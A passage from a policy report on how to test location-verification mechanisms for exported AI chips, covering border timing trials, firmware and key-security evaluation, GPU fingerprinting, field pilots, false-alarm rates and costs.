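| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

The table applies separately to each kind of error. To show that the rates of false clearances and of failures to clear honest machines are each below 1 per cent, testers would need to test about 300 machines on each side of the border and find no errors.

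Pinging 30 machines 100 times each does not provide 3,000 independent tests, because pings from one machine usually follow the same cables and are compared with the same calibration curve. If a route through an internet exchange in another country makes a machine look too far away on Monday morning, it will probably do the same on Monday afternoon. Repeated pings help the server find the quickest reply from one site, but they provide little information about other sites.

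Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent measurements by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* – 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of measurements per site and *ρ* is the correlation between measurements at the same site. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 pings would be equivalent to about 59 independent trials. Testers who saw no failures could then claim only that the failure rate was below 5 per cent, rather than below 0.1 per cent. A real trial could estimate *ρ* from the timing errors, which vary even when every classification is correct.

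Separate sites can also share a weakness. If fifty data centres all buy their connection from one provider, they might all fail when that provider changes its routes. The testers should therefore limit the number of sites per provider and report how many providers, cities and machines the trial covered.

Finding 3,000 separate sites near one border is probably unrealistic, especially in the 210 days that the June text allows. About 300 on each side is more plausible if most are rented servers. Some preparation could begin with existing data, such as the ping times that IAPS took from the company WonderNetwork for its illustrative case study of Japan and China. Such records can show which routes are slow before anyone installs a machine, but they can't replace a blind trial.

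Divided equally among the three distances, 300 machines would give only 100 per distance on each side, enough to show a failure rate below about 3 per cent at each. The testers should still publish the results by distance, because an overall figure could hide that a system works at 200 kilometres but fails at 10. If it does fail close to the border, the Secretary could require audits there and keep pings for the rest of the country. IAPS also suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo navigation satellites at border sites, but owners would have to install antennas to receive them.

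## Testing the chip's identity and firmware against attack

A border trial measures the location system on the assumption that the genuine chip answers every ping. But better timing would not expose a copied key, which lets another computer answer in the chip's place. It would also miss altered firmware, which is just as serious because the genuine chip may then sign whatever its owner wants, including a false statement that its firmware is unchanged.

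The damage an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on which key it is. A key that belongs to one chip lets the attacker impersonate only that chip. The manufacturer's keys are more powerful. An attacker could use the firmware-signing key to sign false firmware for every chip of that model, or the key that vouches for new chips to create identities for chips that don't exist. Manufacturers do lose signing keys. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two expired Nvidia certificates for signing Windows drivers, and criminals used them to sign malware. Those certificates weren't for GPU firmware, but the theft shows why an evaluator should examine how the manufacturer handles its keys as well as the chip.

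### What an evaluator examines

| Subject | What should happen | A basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Each chip has its own key, which never leaves it | Try to read the key through software, debugging functions and laboratory equipment |
| Secure start-up | The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Install altered firmware and restart |
| Updates and rollback | The chip accepts new firmware and refuses old versions with known flaws | Install an old version; cut the power during an update |
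| Attestation | The signed statement changes whenever the firmware does | Change one thing at a time; send the server an old reply |
| Physical tampering | Opening or disturbing the chip does not reveal the key | Attack sample chips in a laboratory |

Rollback is an easily overlooked attack in which an owner reinstalls old firmware to exploit a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. It can work because the manufacturer's signature on the old version remains valid. To prevent it, the chip needs a permanent record of the oldest version it may run. The landmark server also checks for outdated firmware, but this check works only if the attestation gives the correct version.

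Attestation can also fail on a chip that nobody has tampered with. Nvidia warns that a repair can cause this on its Hopper chips. If part of a chip's memory becomes faulty, a diagnostic tool can permanently switch that part off, and the chip continues to work normally. But the repair changes the physical measurements in the attestation, and driver versions before r550.127.05 don't accept the change as valid. A location system that relied on one of these older drivers could report a repaired chip as a tampered one. Testers should include repaired chips in their samples, along with tampered ones.

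### The existing methods

Nobody designed the existing security schemes for an AI chip whose owner is the attacker, but an evaluator can borrow from several of them.

| Method | What it tests | Who runs it | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The manufacturer's security claims | A licensed laboratory, with a certification body checking its work | About 3 person-months of attack testing for a new chip, plus document reviews | Whatever the manufacturer leaves out of its claims |
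| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptography and the handling of keys | An accredited laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner | Often 18 to 30 months | The location check itself and, at lower levels, most physical attacks |
| NIST firmware guidance | Protection and recovery of firmware | The manufacturer, or a laboratory it hires | No fixed period | Leads to no certificate |
| Source-code review | Mistakes in the firmware | Any team the manufacturer admits | Weeks to months | Flaws in the circuits |
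| Formal verification | Whether code matches a mathematical specification | Specialists, usually with the developers | Months to years | Anything outside the specification |

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects and from whom, and a laboratory tests those claims. A chip could therefore earn a certificate for protecting customers' data even if nobody had tested the key that its location check relies on.

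What a certificate shows about a chip's security also depends on the level of vulnerability analysis. Common Criteria has five levels, each aimed at a stronger attacker. According to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, an evaluation at the second level would not consider attacks that need "Moderate" or higher potential. Extracting a key from a modern chip in a laboratory would probably need at least that much, so a certificate at that level or below would provide no evidence that the chip can resist such an attack.

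FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data or sign messages. A laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and controls who can use its keys. These checks are useful evidence about a chip's signatures if the module includes the key that signs location replies. A chip can contain several separate keys, so the evaluator should confirm in the module's published security policy that this one is included.

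NIST has also published guidance on firmware for more than a decade. Its guidelines for servers set requirements for secure updates and for protecting the keys that authorise them. A related document describes how a machine should measure its start-up firmware and report the result. In 2018 NIST extended the approach to other computer components, asking manufacturers to protect firmware, detect unauthorised changes and restore a good version. These documents make a good checklist, but restoring good firmware is mainly useful when the chip's owner wants it restored, which a smuggler who has deliberately replaced it would not.

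A source-code review can find mistakes that testers would take months to discover from outside. It works best on the small amount of code that runs first, checks signatures and handles keys. Reviewers can still miss mistakes, and they can't see what happens when an attacker disturbs the circuits. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, notes that such interference can make a chip skip an instruction or reverse the result of a test. An attacker could therefore get past a signature check even if its code is correct.

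Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. When Australian researchers verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009, the proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, though tools have improved since then. The proof also holds only if the hardware works correctly, and a physical attacker tries to make it malfunction. Proofs are most useful for short, stable pieces of code, such as the rollback check.

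None of the full certification schemes fits comfortably into the 210 days that the June text allows, but a fixed-time evaluation might. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that those running a scheme can plan the whole evaluation in advance. The standard includes penetration testing, in which the evaluators attack the product, and a way to calculate how difficult each attack was. However, a chip may survive only because the evaluators ran out of time.

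### Rating one attack

Common Criteria laboratories score each successful attack by the effort it requires, and this score is called the attack potential. For smartcards and similar chips, they use the table in ENISA's guidance. The points below come from the February 2025 draft of that guidance. Its web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text of December 2025 as the version that now applies, so an evaluator should check the points against that text.

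The laboratory scores each attack twice. "Identification" covers developing the attack and showing that it works. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another chip, by someone else who has the instructions. Suppose that a team extracts an AI chip's key with expensive laboratory equipment. The details of this attack are invented, but the points are ENISA's:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Identification | Exploitation |
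|---|---|---:|---:|
| Time | More than a month to develop, less than a week to repeat | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | An expert each time | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge | Documents that the manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement; nothing further to repeat it | 2 | 0 |
| Access | 20 chips to develop, fewer than 10 to repeat | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Machines costing more than €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Special samples | None | 0 | Not applicable |
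| **Total** | | **18** | **14** |

The two totals add up to 32. ENISA's bands are 16 to 20 for Basic, 21 to 24 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 for Moderate, and 31 or more for High. If this is the easiest attack anyone can find, the chip resists attackers with High potential, which is the best possible result.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. If attackers could easily rent the equipment, the laboratory might reclassify it from "bespoke" to "specialised". This would remove two points from each column, lowering the total to 28 and the result to Moderate. If the extracted key were a master key shared by all the chips, ENISA's general rule would allow no exploitation points, because the instructions could include the key. The total would fall to 18, or Basic, even though the first extraction would be just as hard.

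The scores fit AI chips imperfectly. The 20 chips in the example would cost $500,000 at Burga's figure of $25,000 per H100, but they add only one point. ENISA tells evaluators to consider the cost of samples, but the points depend on the number of samples. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, points out that connected devices also differ from smartcards in that manufacturers regularly patch them and attacks that spread to many devices at once are catastrophic. The general Common Criteria table uses different points and doesn't separate developing an attack from repeating it, so a report should always name the table used for a score.

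A score can't replace an estimate of the dollar costs that determine whether smuggling is profitable. It is more useful for comparing attacks and identifying which assumptions matter. An evaluator can use the scoring method without seeking a certificate, but should publish the reasoning for each factor. In a formal evaluation, the manufacturer may challenge the evaluator's score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree.

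### Certificates that AI chips hold

Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The certificate is at level 2 out of 4, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. Level 2 requires that tampering leave physical evidence, such as a broken seal or a damaged coating. This evidence helps only if someone inspects the chip, and a smuggler can avoid inspection.

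The H100's certificate also took a long time, at least 29 months. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* in sec-certs' database of security certificates shows the chip under laboratory test from 22 February 2024, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* shows it still in NIST's process in August 2026. By then Nvidia was selling a newer generation. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

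Much of this time can be spent in a queue. An Amazon security component was on NIST's list for 377 days before its validation in June 2026, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that it waited 329 of those days for a review to begin. An Intel component waited 250 days out of 341, according to sec-certs. The queue may have shortened since then. sec-certs also shows that the security controller for Nvidia's Vera, a processor that works alongside its GPUs, entered the process on 21 August 2026 and reached review 26 days later. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must first pay NIST's fee, and review then depends on available staff.

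Other certificates from the same manufacturers cover different kinds of product. Nvidia has a Common Criteria certificate from February 2026 for software used in cars, which sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists at level EAL4+. A brief search found no Common Criteria certificate for a data-centre GPU. In July 2026 AMD was waiting for a FIPS review of the security coprocessor in a desktop processor, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). On 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of products still in laboratory testing showed no Nvidia product and only one from AMD, a programmable chip called Versal. One product on the list was hidden from public view, and the list excludes products whose test reports have already reached NIST.

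So a government could not rely on existing certificates for the first rule. The H100's certificate is evidence that the chip's cryptography works as documented, but it doesn't show that the chip can prevent a determined owner from extracting its key.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of features in server chips that keep a customer's data secret from the company running the server. It relies on attestation to show the customer that the protections are switched on. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) note that current methods of identifying a chip in a location check use keys from Nvidia's version of confidential computing. Weaknesses in the technology therefore matter for export controls too.

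In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the versions built into server processors:

| Attack | Products affected | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with older memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer memory | Under $1,000 |

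All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to withstand such attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. The TEE.fail researchers also reported that keys taken from a server processor could undermine the protections of an Nvidia GPU connected to it, though they did not claim to have extracted the GPU's own key. Nvidia responded that physical security controls reduced the risk.

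That answer may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but it doesn't help BIS, because the person with physical access may be the smuggler. Citing Nvidia's own documentation, Tee and Happel write that the company's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people who have the hardware.

The researchers who developed these attacks were specialists, so the low prices don't mean that anyone could do the same. But equipment costing less than €10,000 counts as "standard" in ENISA's table and adds only three points across both columns, compared with 11 for the equipment in the worked example. An evaluator should therefore find out which component signs a location reply. If the server's ordinary processor signs it, the 2025 findings apply directly. If the GPU signs it with its own key, the findings are a warning about the surrounding system, and the GPU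 still needs its own tests.

### Red teams, bounties and prizes

A hired red team can spend months on one chip with the manufacturer's documents and unlocked samples. The samples save time but could make an attack look easier than it would be for a smuggler. ENISA sensibly has evaluators score the attack both as they carried it out, with extra points for how hard the samples would be to obtain, and as an outsider would have to do it. The lower score normally counts. The main exception is an attack that would be impractical without the samples, provided the samples are not public and the manufacturer formally confirms that chips in the field lack the function that helped the evaluators.

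A red team may also share its employer's blind spots. A bug bounty instead invites many outsiders to attack a product and pays those who find flaws. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a bug bounty for hardware, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), from July to October 2020. The targets were experimental processors with new defences against attacks that use software to exploit weaknesses in hardware.

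DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 processors and found 10 vulnerabilities, seven rated critical and three rated high. That is about 1,300 hours per vulnerability, though the average researcher contributed only around 22 hours. The developers fixed some of the flaws during the contest, and the researchers checked the repairs. The news release lists four repairs, but DARPA's programme page lists three.

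Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, firmware and operating system interacted. This is a strong reason to test a location check as a complete system, because separate reviews of the chip and its software could both miss such a flaw. DARPA supplied vulnerable programs for the researchers to exploit, but most of the reports came from an open challenge to write their own. A government bounty should likewise reward any false location that the server accepts, however the attacker produces it.

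The FETT contest supports a narrower conclusion than DARPA's, which was that it had proved the value of the defences. The processors were emulations running on programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, and the researchers reached them over the internet. Nobody could open a processor, measure its power use or disturb its circuits, so FETT tested almost no attacks that require physical access to a chip. Its approach would suit a first search for firmware flaws, and DARPA (2021) released the testing platform as open source so that others could use it.

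Prizes can cover physical attacks if the organisers supply enough chips. In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi offered $10,000, later raised to $20,000, to anyone who could extract a secret from its new RP2350 chip. By January 2025 it had announced four winners. But the RP2350 costs about a dollar, so entrants could afford to destroy many of them. Giving two H100s to each of 20 teams would cost $1 million before any prize money. The organisers could spend less by providing faulty chips whose security circuits still work.

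An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a chip is secure. Skilled attackers may not have entered, and someone who found a flaw might earn more by selling it to smugglers. If the chips are already in use, the government could pay for a report immediately but delay publishing it until the manufacturer has had time to fix the flaw.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has long used seals and cameras that it leaves, sometimes for months, in plants the inspected country controls. Before approving such equipment for routine use, the IAEA requires a vulnerability assessment, normally by specialists who did not design it. They look for ways to open the device, copy it or make it give a false result without leaving a trace, and the designers correct serious weaknesses before approval. The IAEA keeps the detailed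 results confidential.

BIS could adopt the same sequence and make approval depend on an independent attack. But IAEA inspectors also return to examine their equipment. They have traditionally taken used metal seals back to headquarters and compared the random marks inside each one with a record made before it was used. A substitute seal may look identical from the outside but will have different marks. Researchers are now trying to do something similar with GPUs.

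### A fingerprint as a second proof of identity

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Tee and Happel propose using these differences to identify a chip without relying on its secret key. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. Each chip tends to produce its own pattern.

The pattern also depends on a random number, called a seed, which the server sends. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many seeds before selling it. Later, the server would send one of those seeds and compare the chip's response with the record. It would never reuse a seed.

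Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running it 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the record and used the other two to identify the chip. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 per cent. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with an interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

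Those intervals are probably too narrow for other chips, since many of the runs came from the same 24 chips. If some chips are consistently harder to recognise, 24 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent of chips. Every chip in the test was in the record, and the program chose the closest match. A real check would also have to reject unknown chips, and the study did not measure how often the program would accept one by mistake.

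Timing is a harder problem, and at present the fingerprint can't replace the signature in a timed check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a signal needs only about 45 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Beijing and back. If an owner could make the program run 1.6 per cent faster, a chip in Beijing could answer as quickly as an unmodified chip in Singapore. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and mention overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed, as one possible cause.

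It could be more useful during an audit, when an inspector controls a powered-on machine and can confirm that nothing else is answering. A stolen key would not be enough to pass that check. But the manufacturer would first need to collect the records. Using a new seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds, and recording them at eight runs each would occupy every chip for nearly 12 hours. An annual audit would need only a few seeds. Chips already abroad would have to be registered during an inspection.

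Some fingerprints identify only the type of chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one based on small rounding differences in calculations, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. It could detect a cheaper chip being passed off as an H100, but not a swap of one genuine H100 for another.

Tee and Happel describe their work as a proof of concept. They have not shown that a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or temperature changes, or that nobody can forge one by simulating the chip. Happel also works for TamperSec, a hardware-security company, so an independent team should repeat the experiment. That team should test several hundred chips from different production batches at high and low temperatures over several months, and include chips missing from the record. A separate red team with access to the published code and, if possible,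 Nvidia's design documents should try to speed up the program and imitate a registered chip.

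## Running a field pilot for cost, false alarms and side effects

Red teams and border trials use machines that the testers set up themselves. In practice, some chips will sit in a warehouse, break down or lose their connection, and each of these events can look like smuggling. A field pilot would run the mechanism on chips in ordinary use for several months, without penalties, to find out how often these false alarms occur and how much work they take to resolve.

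### What happens to chips in ordinary use

Pings can't reach a chip in storage or transit, so the rule needs a deadline for a new chip's first check. The right deadline depends on how long lawful buyers take to install their chips, which a pilot can record. Suppose exporters ship 200,000 chips a year and 5 per cent of the lawful ones are still in their boxes after 120 days. A 120-day deadline would then cause up to 10,000 false alarms a year. A longer deadline would cause fewer false alarms but give smugglers more time.

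Repairs cause a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, a fleet of one million would have 4,500 chips replaced each year, and each would appear to be missing if nobody updated the records. Repairs alone would then cause more than four times as many false alarms as a limit of one per 1,000 chips per year allows.

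Smugglers could also report diverted chips as broken. A pilot would show the normal failure rate, so that BIS could question an operator who claimed to have lost 5 per cent of its chips in a year. The supercomputing centre's rate comes from only one site and amounts to about five chips a year, so the rate in a hot warehouse in Johor could be quite different.

A network fault can cut off every chip in a data centre at once. The pilot should record the cause and length of every outage, so that BIS can decide how long a chip may be out of contact before a company has to report it. If 99 per cent of outages ended within three days, for example, a one-week limit would probably be long enough.

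Some data centres have no outside connection by design. Connecting one for a few minutes a month would allow pings but defeat the purpose of isolating it. The CAIS Action Fund points out that such sites could use audits or company certifications instead. The pilot should include at least one isolated site to find out what these alternatives cost and whether auditors can get access.

Local law may also restrict the pilot. The reply to a ping is mostly technical data, but the accompanying records could include network addresses and staff names, which privacy laws may protect. Some countries restrict sending data abroad or disclosing details of critical infrastructure, and an operator may have promised its customers not to reveal where their servers are. Lawyers in each country should review the exact list of data before anyone installs the software. How long the review takes is also a useful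 result, since thousands of operators might need the same advice.

### Three stages, with rules for stopping

The pilot should start where a mistake would do the least harm. The sizes and limits below are suggestions.

| Stage | Size and length | Main purpose | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned cluster in the United States | 500 chips at one site for 6 weeks | Find crashes, slowdowns and unexpected data transfers | The mechanism crashes a job, slows a standard job by more than 0.5%, or sends data that is not on the agreed list |
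| Commercial operators in the United States | 5,000 chips at 10 sites for 12 weeks | Measure false alarms during customers' real work | The mechanism interrupts a customer's service, or causes five separate false alarms |
| Volunteer operators abroad | 20,000 chips at 60 sites for 26 weeks | Measure the effects of weaker networks, storage, repairs and local law | Location data leaks, a local regulator objects, or unresolved alarms pile up for more than 30 days |

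In the government cluster, the testers can unplug cables, cut the power and replace chips without harming a customer. The chips never leave the building, so any alarm about diversion is false. The Energy Department's laboratories already have suitable machines, and the government needs no new legal power to test chips it owns.

The limit of five false alarms in the second stage comes from the target of one per 1,000 chips per year. At that rate, 5,000 chips would produce about one false alarm in 12 weeks. If alarms were independent, the chance of five or more would be below 1%, so five alarms with separate causes would be strong evidence that the mechanism misses the target.

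The overseas stage should include more than large cloud companies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Buyers outside the computing industry may have less reliable networks and no staff assigned to answer questions from BIS. The organisers should pay some small operators to take part, and should include a reseller's warehouse.

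Volunteers are still likely to be more honest and better organised than the average buyer, so the pilot will probably underestimate the false-alarm rate. It also won't measure detection unless the testers stage some diversions. With the owner's agreement and any necessary export permission, they could move a few servers to another country without telling the people who monitor the alarms.

A government body with no stake in the result, such as NIST, should decide when to stop the pilot. The team could resume after finding and correcting the cause of the failure, but a second failure of the same kind should end the stage.

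If the first stage began four weeks after enactment, the second would end around day 154, which leaves eight weeks to prepare the 210-day report. The overseas stage would end around day 336, too late to inform the report or the proposed rule unless the pilot started before enactment.

### False alarms in a fleet of one million

Suppose that one million exported chips are in use and smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of them. Suppose also that a check detects 95 per cent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The check would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 diverted chips, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 that were not diverted. About half the alarms would be false, even though the check would classify about 99 per cent of all chips correctly.

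The proportion depends heavily on how common smuggling is:

| Share of chips diverted | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 3% | 28,500 | 9,700 | 25% |

The same mechanism could therefore produce mostly useful alarms in a country that smugglers use heavily and mostly useless ones in a country they avoid. This is a good reason for the Secretary to set different requirements for different regions.

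The false-alarm rate also needs a time period. If the check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of correctly located chips every month, chosen at random each time, about 11 per cent of them, or more than 110,000 chips, would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. The same badly connected sites would probably fail repeatedly, so the alarms would affect fewer chips but frustrate their owners more.

A second check can remove many false alarms before BIS opens an investigation. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms. The table shows the effect of clearing half the false alarms and of clearing 90 per cent. The figures are based on 10 hours per investigation and 1,800 working hours per employee a year, so one employee can investigate 180 alarms a year.

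| Checks before an investigation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong | BIS staff needed for a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% | 108 |
| Two; the second clears half the false alarms | 9,025 | 4,950 | 35% | 78 |
| Two; the second clears 90% of the false alarms | 9,025 | 990 | 10% | 56 |

The second check also wrongly clears 475 diverted chips, which lowers the overall detection rate from 95 to about 90 per cent. The second check can clear most of the false alarms only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a broken network route caused the alarm, another ping along the same route will probably cause another. A live video call in which staff show the chip would be more useful.

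Even 56 investigators would be far more than the Congressional Budget Office has told Congress to expect. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for the version of the bill that the House committee approved in March, puts BIS's extra work at the equivalent of 10 full-time employees. They could investigate 1,800 alarms a year if they did nothing else. But the estimate is based on writing regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and doesn't mention investigating alarms from location checks.

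BIS would need fewer staff if it investigated sites instead of individual chips. One phone call might explain why 2,000 chips in one building went silent on the same morning. If the 10,015 alarms left after the better second check came from 100 sites, BIS would have 100 cases, though each would take much longer than 10 hours. The pilot should count both chips and cases.

Grouping alarms gives smugglers an opportunity, because an owner could remove 50 chips during a real outage that stopped 2,000 from responding. BIS should close a case only when every chip has responded again or the owner has accounted for it.

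### What the checks cost

Published cost estimates for ping-based checks cover different things. IAPS estimated under $1 million, including several years of maintenance, but Avellar and Grunewald use that figure for firmware development alone. They add landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which would bring their five-year total to roughly $13 million to $64 million. Both figures come from IAPS's earlier work, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm it.

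Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating alarms. At CBO's average of $240,000 per employee, the 56 investigators in the example would cost about $13 million a year, slightly more than the highest estimate for the servers. Together, the investigators and the most expensive server network would cost about $26 million, or $2,900 per diverted chip found. The cost per chip would probably rise in later years, after the system had found most of the chips that smugglers diverted before it started.

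CBO's estimate could also mislead readers about what companies would pay for the security mechanisms. CBO concluded that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, but that conclusion covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. The law that defines such mandates excludes conditions for obtaining a licence, so the estimate provides no evidence that the mechanisms are cheap.

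CSET's September 2026 study, the most direct comparison of methods, favoured pings over physical inspections. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET found pings the cheapest option. The summary on CSET's *export controls* page instead describes them as more cost-effective. According to that summary, which gives no dollar figures, the best system would probably add a small number of inspections.

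The cheapest method may not be the most cost-effective. A signed statement from a company probably costs less than either method, but it may detect nothing. CSET's cost comparison also left out the methods that failed its four criteria, so it doesn't show that pings find more diverted chips per dollar than video checks or random return requests.

Avellar and Grunewald compare a wider range of methods, but they rate effectiveness by judgement instead of estimating a cost per diverted chip:

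| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | High | Firmware, landmark servers, investigating alarms | No view of chips in storage or transit |
| On-site inspection | High | Inspectors' time and travel | Replica servers and false labels |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Secure cameras and their installation | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Staff time at both ends | Synthetic video, though unpredictable instructions make it harder |
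| Random return request | High | Shipping, spare chips, secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas, or a chip rushed back from another country |

Random return requests work best as a way to sample sites. If 1 per cent of all chips were missing, BIS would need to request about 100 chips at random to find one that the owner couldn't produce. At an illustrative $500 per request, finding it would cost $50,000. But if smugglers had emptied a whole data centre, requesting any one of its chips could expose them and might lead BIS to thousands more missing chips.

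Avellar and Grunewald think these requests would be a small burden, since data centres already replace faulty chips. They suggest BIS could lend operators substitutes from a reserve stock. They may underestimate the disruption at some sites. Removing one H100 can mean shutting down a server that holds eight, and some of Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips in a single liquid-cooled rack. A pilot should record how long each machine is out of service.

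The pilot should also test the proposed deadline of 24 to 48 hours. A courier could fly from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within a day, so a smuggler might return a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require a recognised shipping company, whose tracking records should show where the parcel started. The testers could ask a few volunteers to try to cheat by sending a chip from a neighbouring country.

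### New vulnerabilities and customers' data

Critics argue that a mechanism meant to catch smugglers could make every customer less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that American and allied governments use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate or disable sensitive computers. Chips that no longer receive updates could keep the flaw for years. The Center cites the Clipper chip as an example. An AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in it in 1994, a year after it was developed. Tech Policy Press also published a warning that location records could be used to map sensitive sites.

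Supporters reply that a signed response opens no hidden access. The CAIS Action Fund describes owner-controlled software that uses the chip's existing attestation features and could not read a customer's data or switch off a chip. This reply is convincing for the exchange itself, because nothing in the exchange lets the server run commands on the chip.

The software around the exchange is a bigger concern. Any program that reads messages from the internet can contain a bug, and a program with administrator rights on thousands of servers would be an attractive target. The bill's cybersecurity clause can't prevent programming mistakes, so testers have to look for them.

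Supporters argue that customers may find it reassuring that they can inspect the software and switch it off, but a smuggler can switch it off too. The system then depends on BIS treating missing reports as suspicious, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

The CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would keep the data unless they had evidence of diversion to report. That is less reassuring if the Secretary keeps a central record of chips, as the June text allows, because someone who stole the record could learn a lot without attacking any chips.

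Four measurements could settle much of this dispute:

| Measurement | How to make it | Result that would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Code added | Compare the software and firmware before and after, and list the permissions of every new program | A large program with administrator rights that reads messages from outside |
| New network exposure | Scan each machine for new ways to connect to it, then send malformed messages | Outsiders can start a connection, crash the program or run their own code |
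| Data collected | Record all the traffic, decrypt it and compare it with the agreed list | Data about customers or their workloads, or records that officials keep without a clear need |
| Performance lost | Run the same job with the mechanism on and off, on alternating days | A repeatable slowdown above the published limit |

A company running the mechanism could reduce the first two risks by having the chip's machine start every connection, so that it never has to accept incoming ones. It could reduce the third by storing only "confirmed" or "unconfirmed" after each check and deleting the timings. The pilot team would still need to keep the raw timings long enough to find the causes of errors, and should set a date for deleting them.

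The performance test needs a large cluster, because a delay that hardly matters on one chip can add up across many. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns of extra components, power use and processing, but software pings need no new components. If a chip signed 200 replies a day and each took 5 milliseconds, it would spend one second a day on them, or about 0.001 per cent of its time.

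Chips that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest one. If signing paused the whole job for one second a day per chip, and no two pauses overlapped, 10,000 chips would cause 10,000 seconds of waiting a day, or almost 12 per cent of the time. This is an extreme case, because a separate security processor on the chip would probably do the signing without interrupting the chip's calculations, and the operator could schedule the checks between jobs. A test on 500 chips would show whether signing causes any pause, and testers could then decide whether they need a larger trial.

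### Foreign customers' trust

Good results on all four measurements might still not persuade foreign buyers. China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips, before any law required such mechanisms. The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed "US AI experts", according to the news report that Schneier quotes.

China's reaction is weaker evidence of what customers elsewhere would do. China is the main target of the export controls, and its government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it has its own reasons to cast doubt on Nvidia's. A cloud company in Malaysia or Germany might weigh the risk differently, especially if a location check made it easier to obtain better chips.

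Some buyers might accept a location check from a manufacturer but not one that the US government requires. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a mandate would suggest growing government control over American AI technology. If that is right, better code will do little to reassure these buyers, because they object to who ordered the check. BIS could compare the government's pilot with Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some overseas cloud companies. It could ask how many of those companies refuse or switch suppliers, and whether they give the same reasons as operators who decline to join the pilot.

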